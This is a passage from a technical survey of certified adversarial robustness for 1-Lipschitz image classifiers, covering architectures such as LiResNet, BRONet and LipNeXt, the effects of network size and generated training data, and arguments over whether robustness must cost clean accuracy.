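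It is uncertain how much of the contrast the loss explains, because the two models also differ in their layers and size. When Prach and colleagues trained both layer types with the same loss for 24 hours, CPL's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 3.7 points higher than AOL's, so the layers do affect the results. But CPL's residual form and large size don't by themselves lead to narrow margins. SLL X-Large is also residual and as large as CPL XL, yet its 73.3% clean accuracy and 47.1% certified accuracy at 108/255 are similar to AOL Large's. The loss is the most likely main cause, but confirming this would require training both networks with both losses.

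Based on this kind of result, Béthune and colleagues recommend training each architecture with a range of loss settings and comparing the resulting curves. Comparing a single training run per method is unfair because each run gives only one point on a curve.

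## Do larger networks and more training data raise certified accuracy?

Ordinary image classifiers usually become more accurate as they grow, but for years certified ones did not. BCOP and Cayley networks lost accuracy with depth, and SOC networks peaked at about 20 layers. Researchers still had a theoretical reason to try larger networks. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary can require d times as many parameters as a rough one, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image).

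Since 2023, larger networks and extra training images have raised the best certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from about 65% to 82%, with most of the gain coming from the extra images. On ImageNet, the best accuracy at this radius has risen from 35% to 41%, and the largest network was trained without extra images.

### A residual block with a computable norm

Very deep ordinary networks rely on residual blocks of the form x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. Hu, Zou and colleagues point out that this bound is exact only if g preserves the direction of the input change it stretches most. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. If g turns an input change of length 1 into a perpendicular change of length 1, their sum has length √2, while the bound is 2. Over 12 such blocks, the actual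 stretch is 64, while the product of the bounds is 4,096.

Their LiResNet avoids the problem by leaving out the activation inside the block, which computes

x + conv(x).

This sum is itself a convolution, whose kernel is the original one with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can therefore estimate the norm of the whole block directly, after opposing terms have cancelled. For example, if the convolution multiplies every pixel by −0.5, the block multiplies it by 0.5, but the usual bound is 1.5. A MaxMin activation after each block makes the network nonlinear.

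A LiResNet block can represent only what a plain convolution can, but its direct path from input to output makes deep networks easier to train. When both networks had 12 blocks and used the EMMA loss, LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about seven percentage points higher than the plain network's.

LiResNet also gave the first useful deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255 across 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, a wider version trained with generated images reached 70.1% certified accuracy.

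### Adding dense layers

Making LiResNet larger helped less beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suspected that small errors in the layers' bounds multiply with depth, making the loss restrict a very deep network too strongly, so they looked for other places to add parameters. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after each change to the network. They trained every network in the table, including the first, partly on generated images.

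| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| + 8 dense layers near the output | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| + orthogonal weights in the layers before them | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| + orthogonal residual weights in the 8 dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| + better generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A dense layer connects every input to every output. Each of the eight dense layers has 2,048 neurons and so about 4.2 million weights, but it takes little computation because it runs once per image instead of once per pixel. Doubling the number of dense layers to 16 added only another 0.3 to 0.4 points.

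To make these layers orthogonal, Hu, Leino and colleagues use the Cholesky decomposition, which writes the matrix VVᵀ as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The layer's weight matrix is then

W = L⁻¹V.

W is orthogonal because WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. For V = [[3, 4], [0, 5]], VVᵀ is [[25, 20], [20, 25]] and L is [[5, 0], [4, 3]]. This gives W = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]], whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular. The Gram–Schmidt process gives the same matrix by scaling the first row to length 1, removing that direction from the second row, and scaling what remains. The residual version replaces V with I + V, so a layer with small parameters stays close to the identity.

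In the same network, the Cholesky layers and the matrix exponential both reached 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.2% for Cayley layers, 77.0% for unconstrained dense layers with a GloRo loss and 75.4% for AOL layers. Of the three orthogonal layers, Cholesky was the fastest, at 32 seconds per epoch against 38 for Cayley and 51 for the exponential.

### BRONet, and how little the type of layer mattered

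BRONet follows LiResNet's overall design but builds its convolutions from block reflectors, uses the logit annealing loss and pools each channel by its l2 norm. Adding generated images to the training data raised its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.2% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100.

Lai and colleagues also compared seven types of convolutional layer inside the LiResNet design, using the same loss and the same generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. Memory limits affected the ranking, because the LOT network could fit only two layers in its main stack and the Cayley network only six, while the BRO network had 12. Even so, the 1.9-point spread is about a quarter of the gain BRONet got from generated images.

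Widening a small network also raised certified accuracy slightly. In ten-layer LipConvnets trained on CIFAR-100 without generated images, doubling the initial width from 32 to 64 channels raised it from 35.4% to 36.7% with BRO layers and from 34.7% to 35.5% with SOC layers.

### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal matrices themselves

Most orthogonal layers compute their weights from free parameters with a formula, which adds work to every training step. *LipNeXt*, by Hu and colleagues, removes the formula by storing orthogonal matrices as the network's weights. The optimizer moves each matrix directly to another orthogonal matrix on the manifold, the smooth curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices of the same size.

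An ordinary gradient step leaves this surface. Let X be the current weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The optimizer first computes

A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX),

which is skew-symmetric. This keeps the part of the gradient that rotates X and drops the part that would stretch it. The update is then

X ← X · exp(−ηA),

where η sets the step size. Both factors are orthogonal, so the new X is too.

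Suppose X is the identity and G = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.01 would give [[0.99, −0.02], [0, 0.99]], which shrinks some vectors. Here A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], and the update rotates X by 0.01 radians without changing any length. LipNeXt combines this rule with a version of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each entry.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every update would take too long, but each step is small. LipNeXt therefore shortens the series according to the size of the step, measured by the Frobenius norm:

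| Norm of the step S | Approximation of exp(S) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + S + S²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | the same, plus S³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | the same, plus S³/6 and S⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

SOC also truncates the exponential series, but it needs more terms than LipNeXt. It applies the series to the layer's whole parameter, which can be large, whereas LipNeXt applies it only to the latest training update.

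The shortened series produces a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. For a rotation by a small angle t, the three-term version stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + t⁴/8. A step with norm below 0.05 cannot rotate any direction by more than 0.035 radians, so the error is at most about one part in five million per update. These errors can add up over many thousands of updates, so at the end of each epoch LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

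A second stabilizer adapts Lookahead, a method that periodically moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. Averaging the current and earlier weight matrices would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a 90° rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt adds up the small steps taken since the earlier point, halves the total, and applies the matrix exponential of the result to the earlier weights, which gives a 45° rotation in this example. Removing the re-projection lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and removing Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%.

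### Shifts in place of convolutions

The optimizer works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that updates a convolution kernel directly while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids kernels in its blocks. It mixes information between pixels by shifting a quarter of the channels by one position, with one sixteenth of all channels moving in each direction (left, right, up and down). The other channels stay in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only reorders numbers and preserves every distance.

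The theorem on single-channel convolutions motivates this choice. With circular padding and a kernel that is small relative to the image, such a convolution preserves all lengths if and only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution is then a shift, up to sign.

Hu and colleagues state the theorem without the condition on kernel size, which makes it false. On a circular signal of length 4, the kernel ½(1, 1, 1, −1) also preserves the l2 norm of every input. They correctly prove that the squares of the entries must sum to 1 and the entries must sum to 1 or −1, but then assume that all the non-zero entries are equal. That doesn't follow, since this kernel meets both conditions and has unequal non-zero entries.

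The theorem does hold for a k by k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, so a 5 by 5 image is large enough for a 3 by 3 kernel. If the kernel has more than one non-zero entry, a copy of it can be shifted so that the copy's first non-zero entry, reading row by row, lies on the original's last one. No other non-zero entries then overlap. Preserving lengths requires the products of overlapping entries to add up to zero, but only one of these products is non-zero, so the kernel can't preserve lengths. LipNeXt's certificates don't depend on the theorem, because they need only the fact that shifts preserve lengths.

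One LipNeXt block transforms its input X in five steps:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, the same for all channels, so that later layers can tell positions apart. Adding a constant doesn't change distances.
2. It multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts some of the resulting channels.
4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which undoes R, and then by a second orthogonal matrix M.
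5. It adds a bias and applies the activation.

Because R differs from block to block, the shifts act on different mixtures of channels. The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slopes are all 1 or −1, so it preserves gradients. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it reproduces MaxMin. After the last block, the network takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

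Hu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 in a network with 256 million parameters:

| Version | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: a quarter of the channels shifted, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No shifts | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| All channels shifted | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| No position numbers | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zeros at the edges, with position numbers | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% |
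| β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The shifts matter far more than the activation. Moving every channel also hurts, perhaps because the network then loses track of where things were.

### What size adds on CIFAR-10

The next table compares networks with and without generated training images. LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss and BRONet uses logit annealing.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
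|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

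LipNeXt has almost the same size and clean accuracy as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size without adding data raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that enlarging the network further continues to raise clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the network learns wide margins on the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

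Adding generated images to the training data largely removes this problem. They raise the certified accuracy of the network with 256 million parameters by 6.0 points at radius 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. With these images, doubling the network's size improves every accuracy figure.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, LipNeXt kept improving up to two billion parameters without generated data. Certified accuracy in this table is measured at an l2 radius of 36/255.

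| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as the best BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, so they might help LipNeXt too, but Hu and colleagues did not try them on ImageNet.

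The paper used separate networks for the larger radius of 1. The two-billion-parameter version reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. The eight-point gain in certified accuracy is the paper's headline result, but the LiResNet is about 40 times smaller, and the paper gives no BRONet figure at this radius. The network trained for radius 1 has 16 points less clean accuracy than the one trained for 36/255.

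LipNeXt is practical to train at its size because its blocks use only matrix multiplications and shifts. On eight H100 GPUs, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is about a twelfth of the size. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern GPUs process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which the format doesn't support. However, bfloat16's coarse rounding could invalidate the robustness proof.

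Hu and colleagues studied width and depth separately on a random selection of 400 ImageNet classes, measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. In the width experiment, all networks had 32 layers, and each step roughly doubled the number of parameters:

| Width | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
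| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Gains from added depth levelled off. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, but was 26.8% with 128. For a fixed budget of one billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result, and the worst choice, 8 very wide layers, was 1.4 points behind. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255.

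### What generated images add

A diffusion model learns from a set of images to turn random noise into similar new ones, and it can generate them for a given class, so they come already labeled. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained one on the training set of each small-image benchmark. They scored the generated images with a separate classifier and discarded the 20% whose labels seemed least plausible. That classifier was first trained on 940 million other images, so the filter introduced some outside information. Filtering changed certified accuracy by only about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

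The mixture of real and generated images mattered much more. This table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for their network with Cholesky layers:

| Real : generated images per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only real | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Only generated | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Trained without generated images, this network reached 69.2% certified accuracy, slightly below the 70.0% of the smaller LiResNet trained with them. The added layers therefore helped little until the training set grew as well.

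In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained LOT and GloRo networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, with 70% generated images in each epoch. Generated data raised the certified accuracy of their best network, a large LOT model, from 64.4% to 69.1% at a radius of 36/255. The gains mostly stopped at one million generated images. An earlier version, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), reports 68.93% for this network with one million, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. This plateau contradicts Brau and colleagues' statement that certified accuracy improves steadily with the number of generated images.

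Training lasted long enough for the network to see the extra images, so the plateau has another cause. Each epoch contained 35,000 generated images, so 600 epochs used about 21 million, enough to go through the largest set twice. Longer training helped only with the extra data. Between 200 and 600 epochs, the large LOT network's certified accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.1% with five million generated images and stayed at about 64.5% without any.

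Researchers have offered two explanations for why generated images help. Hu, Leino and colleagues think generated images are easier to classify than real ones, so a Lipschitz network can use less of its limited capacity on outliers and images close to the decision boundary. In support, they observe that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. Altstidl and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. In their experiments, certified accuracy improved most where the extra images most reduced the gap between training and test accuracy.

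In Altstidl and colleagues' longest runs, generated images added 2.5 points for the smallest GloRo network and 2.9 for the largest, and 4.3 points for the smallest LOT network and 4.7 for the largest. This favours overfitting over lack of capacity as the main problem, because larger networks should gain less from generated images if capacity were the main limit. LipNeXt's loss of certified accuracy when it grew without more data also favours overfitting. Both effects may still contribute, especially in smaller networks.

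### Five points for every doubling

Generated images come from a model that has seen only the original training set, so training on them doesn't show how much new photographs would help. To study the effect of real images, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

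At that rate, 20 more points would require 16 times as many photographs, or 800,000 instead of 50,000. The trend must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it had begun to do so on MNIST, where the networks already do well. On CIFAR-100, the curve was almost flat for very small training sets. Prach and Lampert report that the trend continued when they enlarged the training set with generated images, whereas Altstidl and colleagues found little gain beyond one million images. Increasing computation alone helped much less.

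Prach and Lampert also tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to fit CIFAR-10 robustly, as Hu, Leino and colleagues had suggested. They trained without data augmentation for 3,000 epochs, using a loss that targeted a margin of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. At that radius, a fully connected AOL network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images but did much worse on test images. Capacity therefore doesn't currently limit these networks on CIFAR-10. They expect larger networks to help once there is far more data, a pattern LipNeXt later showed.

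A constructed problem shows why a robust classifier might need so many examples. Each input is a list of numbers. All but the last are 1 or −1, chosen at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each combination. The last number is tiny, and it is positive for one label and negative for the other. A classifier that uses only the last number is always right on unaltered inputs, but a small change can erase that number. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the rule, and because the rule is arbitrary, it can learn a combination's label only by seeing that combination in training. With 20 random numbers there are about a million combinations. A training set of 10,000 examples covers at most 1% of them, so robust accuracy is at most 50.5% on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

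Real photographs are more regular, but CIFAR-10 has a similar faint signal. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the total variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A robust classifier cannot use most of that information, because small perturbations can overwrite it.

### Why there is no certified transformer to match

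Transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many image classifiers, are an obvious candidate for scaling. They divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weights are the softmax of inner products between tokens.

These inner products are the obstacle to a certificate. In a linear layer, fixed weights multiply the input, but in attention the input helps determine the weights that multiply it. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, c and −c, and let the weights depend directly on their products. For the first token, all the products are 0, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If that token moves from 0 to a very small value t, the layer gives more weight to c and less to −c, and the output becomes approximately

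t · (2c² + 1)/3.

For c = 10, the output moves 67 times as far as the input, and for c = 100, more than 6,000 times as far. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite bound exists for real images, but it can be far too large to certify anything.

Brau and colleagues describe several ways to give attention a Lipschitz bound. One replaces the inner product between tokens with their negative squared distance, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another rescales the attention scores before the softmax. LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer, replaces every component that lacks a Lipschitz bound. It compares tokens by the angle between them and replaces layer normalization, which divides by a token's spread and can amplify changes without limit when that spread is close to zero.

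Lipschitz transformers have not produced competitive certificates. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried Lipschitz versions of attention and found that they performed worse than LiResNet. In 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that they considered Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

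Certified networks instead mix information across an image using weights that do not depend on the image. Hu, Leino and colleagues tried layers that combine all positions with fixed learned weights, and certified accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. LipNeXt's shifts are simpler and move information only one pixel per block, so distant parts of an image can influence each other only after many blocks or in the final pooling.

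## How much clean accuracy does a certificate cost, and is the cost unavoidable?

The most accurate certified network for CIFAR-10 that uses no extra training data classifies 85.0% of unmodified test images correctly. An ordinary ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained in 2026 classifies 92.95% correctly. By that measure, requiring a certificate lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, even though the certified network is more than twenty times as large.

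### Results from 2021 to 2026

The table gives the percentage clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 for networks trained only on the original images. Most rows come from the comparison that Hu and colleagues compiled for LipNeXt. That comparison omits CRC-Lip, the 2022 method with a small curved network as its last layer, so its row comes from Singla and Feizi.

| Network | Clean: CIFAR-10 | Clean: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 at 36 | at 72 | at 108 | CIFAR-100 at 36 | at 72 | at 108 |
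|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 74.6 | 43.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| CPL XL (2022) | 78.5 | 47.8 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| SOC-20 (2022) | 76.3 | 47.8 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 |
| LOT-20 (2022) | 77.1 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| AOL Large (2022) | 71.6 | 43.7 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
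| CRC-Lip (2022) | 79.4 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 73.3 | 47.8 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| Sandwich (2023) | – | 46.3 | – | – | – | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| LiResNet (2023) | 81.0 | 53.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | 54.3 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters (2026) | 81.5 | 53.3 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
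| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters (2026) | 85.0 | 57.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |

The figures in the SOC row match the 2022 version with certificate regularization, although Hu and colleagues credit them to the original 2021 paper. The CRC-Lip row shows one network per dataset, LipConvnet-15 for CIFAR-10 and LipConvnet-25 for CIFAR-100. Singla and Feizi's best CIFAR-10 figures over all depths are slightly higher, at 79.57%, 67.13%, 53.17% and 38.60%, but no single network reached all four. Their CIFAR-100 certificates check only ten of the 100 classes.

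From the first row to the last, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 10.4 points, and certified accuracy rose by 11.8, 12.4 and 11.2 points at the three radii. The Cayley network of 2021 was therefore far from the point where raising certified accuracy required lowering clean accuracy.

At the largest radius, 108/255, though, no later network in the table matches the 49.0% certified accuracy that AOL Large reached on CIFAR-10 in 2022. SLL X-Large is also ahead of LipNeXt at this radius, although Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only one that is. The larger LipNeXt has 13.4 points more clean accuracy than AOL Large. Its certified accuracy is 9.2 points higher at 36/255 and 2.4 points higher at 72/255, but 5.7 points lower at 108/255.

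All but four of the CIFAR-10 networks are worse than some other network on all four measures. The four exceptions, in order of clean accuracy, are AOL Large (71.6%), SLL X-Large (73.3%), the smaller LipNeXt (81.5%) and the larger LipNeXt (85.0%). As clean accuracy rises across these four, certified accuracy at 108/255 falls, from 49.0% to 47.1%, 45.9% and 43.3%. Changing the loss can trade one kind of accuracy for the other within a single network, so AOL's lead at 108/255 may come as much from training for wide margins as from its layers.

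CIFAR-100 shows no such pattern. The larger LipNeXt has the best figure in every column, tying with SLL at 108/255. However, at 36/255 the certificate covers only 77% of its correct answers on CIFAR-100, compared with 86% on CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with uncertified networks

The ResNet-18 is an ordinary baseline. Networks pre-trained on far larger image collections exceed 99% on CIFAR-10. Extra data also helps certified networks. The largest LipNeXt reached 92.7% with generated images, which nearly closes the gap to the ResNet-18, but it used more data and about 45 times as many parameters.

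Clean accuracy falls further when the size of the network is kept roughly fixed. Chiron and colleagues' Lipschitz version of ResNet-18, with a Lipschitz limit of 4, had 78.2% clean accuracy, 14.8 points below the ordinary network. With a limit of 128, it certified almost nothing, yet its clean accuracy was still only 88.6%. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from the changed layers and training rather than the demand for wide margins.

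Part of the drop in clean accuracy is probably avoidable. Prach and Lampert designed a 1-Lipschitz architecture, without max pooling or batch normalization, that reached 93.2% clean accuracy when trained with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy in a separate training run with another.

Béthune and colleagues show that restricting a network to be 1-Lipschitz need not reduce its accuracy. Every ordinary feed-forward network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and g/L is a 1-Lipschitz function that gives the same answers, because dividing all the scores by L leaves their order unchanged. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which requires an extremely convoluted boundary. However, dividing by L does not provide a useful certified radius, since it shrinks the margins too.

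### A classifier that pays nothing

If images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and certifiably robust at once. Let A and B be the sets of all images of two classes, and suppose that every image in A is at least r away from every image in B. Write d_A(x) for the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and d_B(x) likewise. Define

f(x) = ½ · (d_B(x) − d_A(x)),

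and answer A where f is positive and B where it is negative.

- **f is 1-Lipschitz.** The distance to a fixed set changes by at most ‖x − x′‖ when x moves to x′. Two such distances enter f, each with a factor of ½, so f changes by at most ½‖x − x′‖ + ½‖x − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.
- **f makes no errors.** For x in A, d_A(x) = 0 and d_B(x) ≥ r, so f(x) ≥ r/2. For x in B, the same reasoning gives f(x) ≤ −r/2.
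- **f certifies r/2.** A perturbation δ changes f by at most ‖δ‖. Since |f(x)| is at least r/2 on every image, no perturbation shorter than r/2 can change its sign. The factor √2 does not appear because there is only one score.

No classifier can guarantee a radius greater than r/2 for all images if two images of different classes lie exactly r apart, because the certified radii of those two images add up to at most r.

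The construction extends to any number of classes by assigning each input the class of its nearest image. A perturbation shorter than r/2 leaves the input less than r/2 from its own class and more than r/2 from every other class.

For some inputs, f understates the safe distance. If A is the single point 0 on a line and B is the single point 1, then f(−5) = ½(6 − 5) = 0.5, but the boundary, at the point 0.5, is 5.5 away. Béthune and colleagues instead use the signed distance function, whose size is the distance to the boundary and whose sign gives the class. They prove that when the boundary is that of the most accurate possible classifier, this function's certificates are exact and no equally accurate classifier has better ones.

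Even so, they don't rule out a trade-off. When the radius exceeds what the separation between classes allows, a classifier can certify a larger distance for some images only by certifying a smaller one for others or misclassifying them. Whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable at a radius of 36/255 therefore depends on how close images of different classes are to one another.

### How far apart are real images?

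Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved a version of the result above and then measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used the l∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The smallest distance between classes in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, or 54 levels, and no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. The usual limit for l∞ attacks is 0.031, so a perfect classifier could withstand attacks more than three times that large on these images.

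MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet gave similar results. For SVHN, a set of 73,257 photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues first had to remove three images that were noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

These measurements do not quite settle the question for l2 certificates. An l2 distance is never smaller than the l∞ distance, so the CIFAR-10 classes are at least 0.212 apart in l2 as well. That guarantees a radius of 0.106, which is less than 36/255 (0.141). But the true l2 separation is almost certainly much larger, because 0.212 would require the two closest images to agree in all but one of their 3,072 values. A radius of 108/255 needs a separation of 0.847, and a root-mean-square difference of four levels per value gives 0.87. Two different photographs are unlikely to be closer than that.

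Yang and colleagues showed that a perfect robust classifier exists for the images in these benchmarks. Their function f is built using the label of every image, including the test images. The larger gap in the argument is the step from these images to photographs in general, for which such a classifier exists only if the benchmarks are representative.

### Cases where the classes overlap

The best-known argument that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable is an example by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) in which the classes overlap. One input feature predicts the label well but is sometimes wrong, and many weaker features are reliable when combined. The strong feature might be 1 or −1 and match the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features might have an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features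 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker allowed to change every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong class 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature has hardly changed. Any classifier with more than 95% clean accuracy has to rely on the weak features, so it is vulnerable to this attack. A robust classifier has to ignore them, which limits its clean accuracy to 95%.

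Yang and colleagues reply that the example lacks the separation between classes that they found in real images. Its classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise is unbounded. The impossibility result also needs an attack strong enough to shift one class's weak features exactly onto the other's. That perturbation has l2 length 0.06 · √10,000 = 6, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes. The attacks in image benchmarks are small compared with the distance between classes.

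A second argument starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when some inputs belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They argue that requiring robustness blurs each class's distribution over the permitted perturbations, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the lowest possible error.

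If one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an equally common class from 1 to 2, a classifier can label every point correctly, but at least a tenth of the points must fail at radius 0.1, wherever it puts the boundary. With a gap of 0.2 between the intervals, no point would have to fail. The Bayes-error argument and the separation argument are therefore mathematically compatible, but they rest on different assumptions about whether photographs of different classes lie within twice the radius of each other.

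Zhang and Sun calculate that no method can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt's 73.2% does not refute this, because their ceiling must refer to a different test. They give 62.84% as the best result of 2023, but CRC-Lip had already certified 67.13% at an l2 radius of 36/255 a year earlier. A more serious doubt is that the ceiling depends on how much the classes overlap, which Zhang and Sun have to estimate from a finite sample because nobody knows the true distribution of images. Yang and colleagues found no images of different classes in that sample within reach of a standard l∞ attack, so a ceiling well below 100% rests largely on assumptions about the images between the observed ones.

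Prach and Lampert object to all arguments of this kind on the grounds that human vision is accurate on these tasks and is hardly affected by such small changes. If people can do this, the data don't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Human vision has no robustness certificate, but the objection only requires that such a classifier exists.

### Why trained networks still pay

A classifier can exist and still be out of reach for a network of limited size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a law of this kind. If a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

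√(n · d / p).

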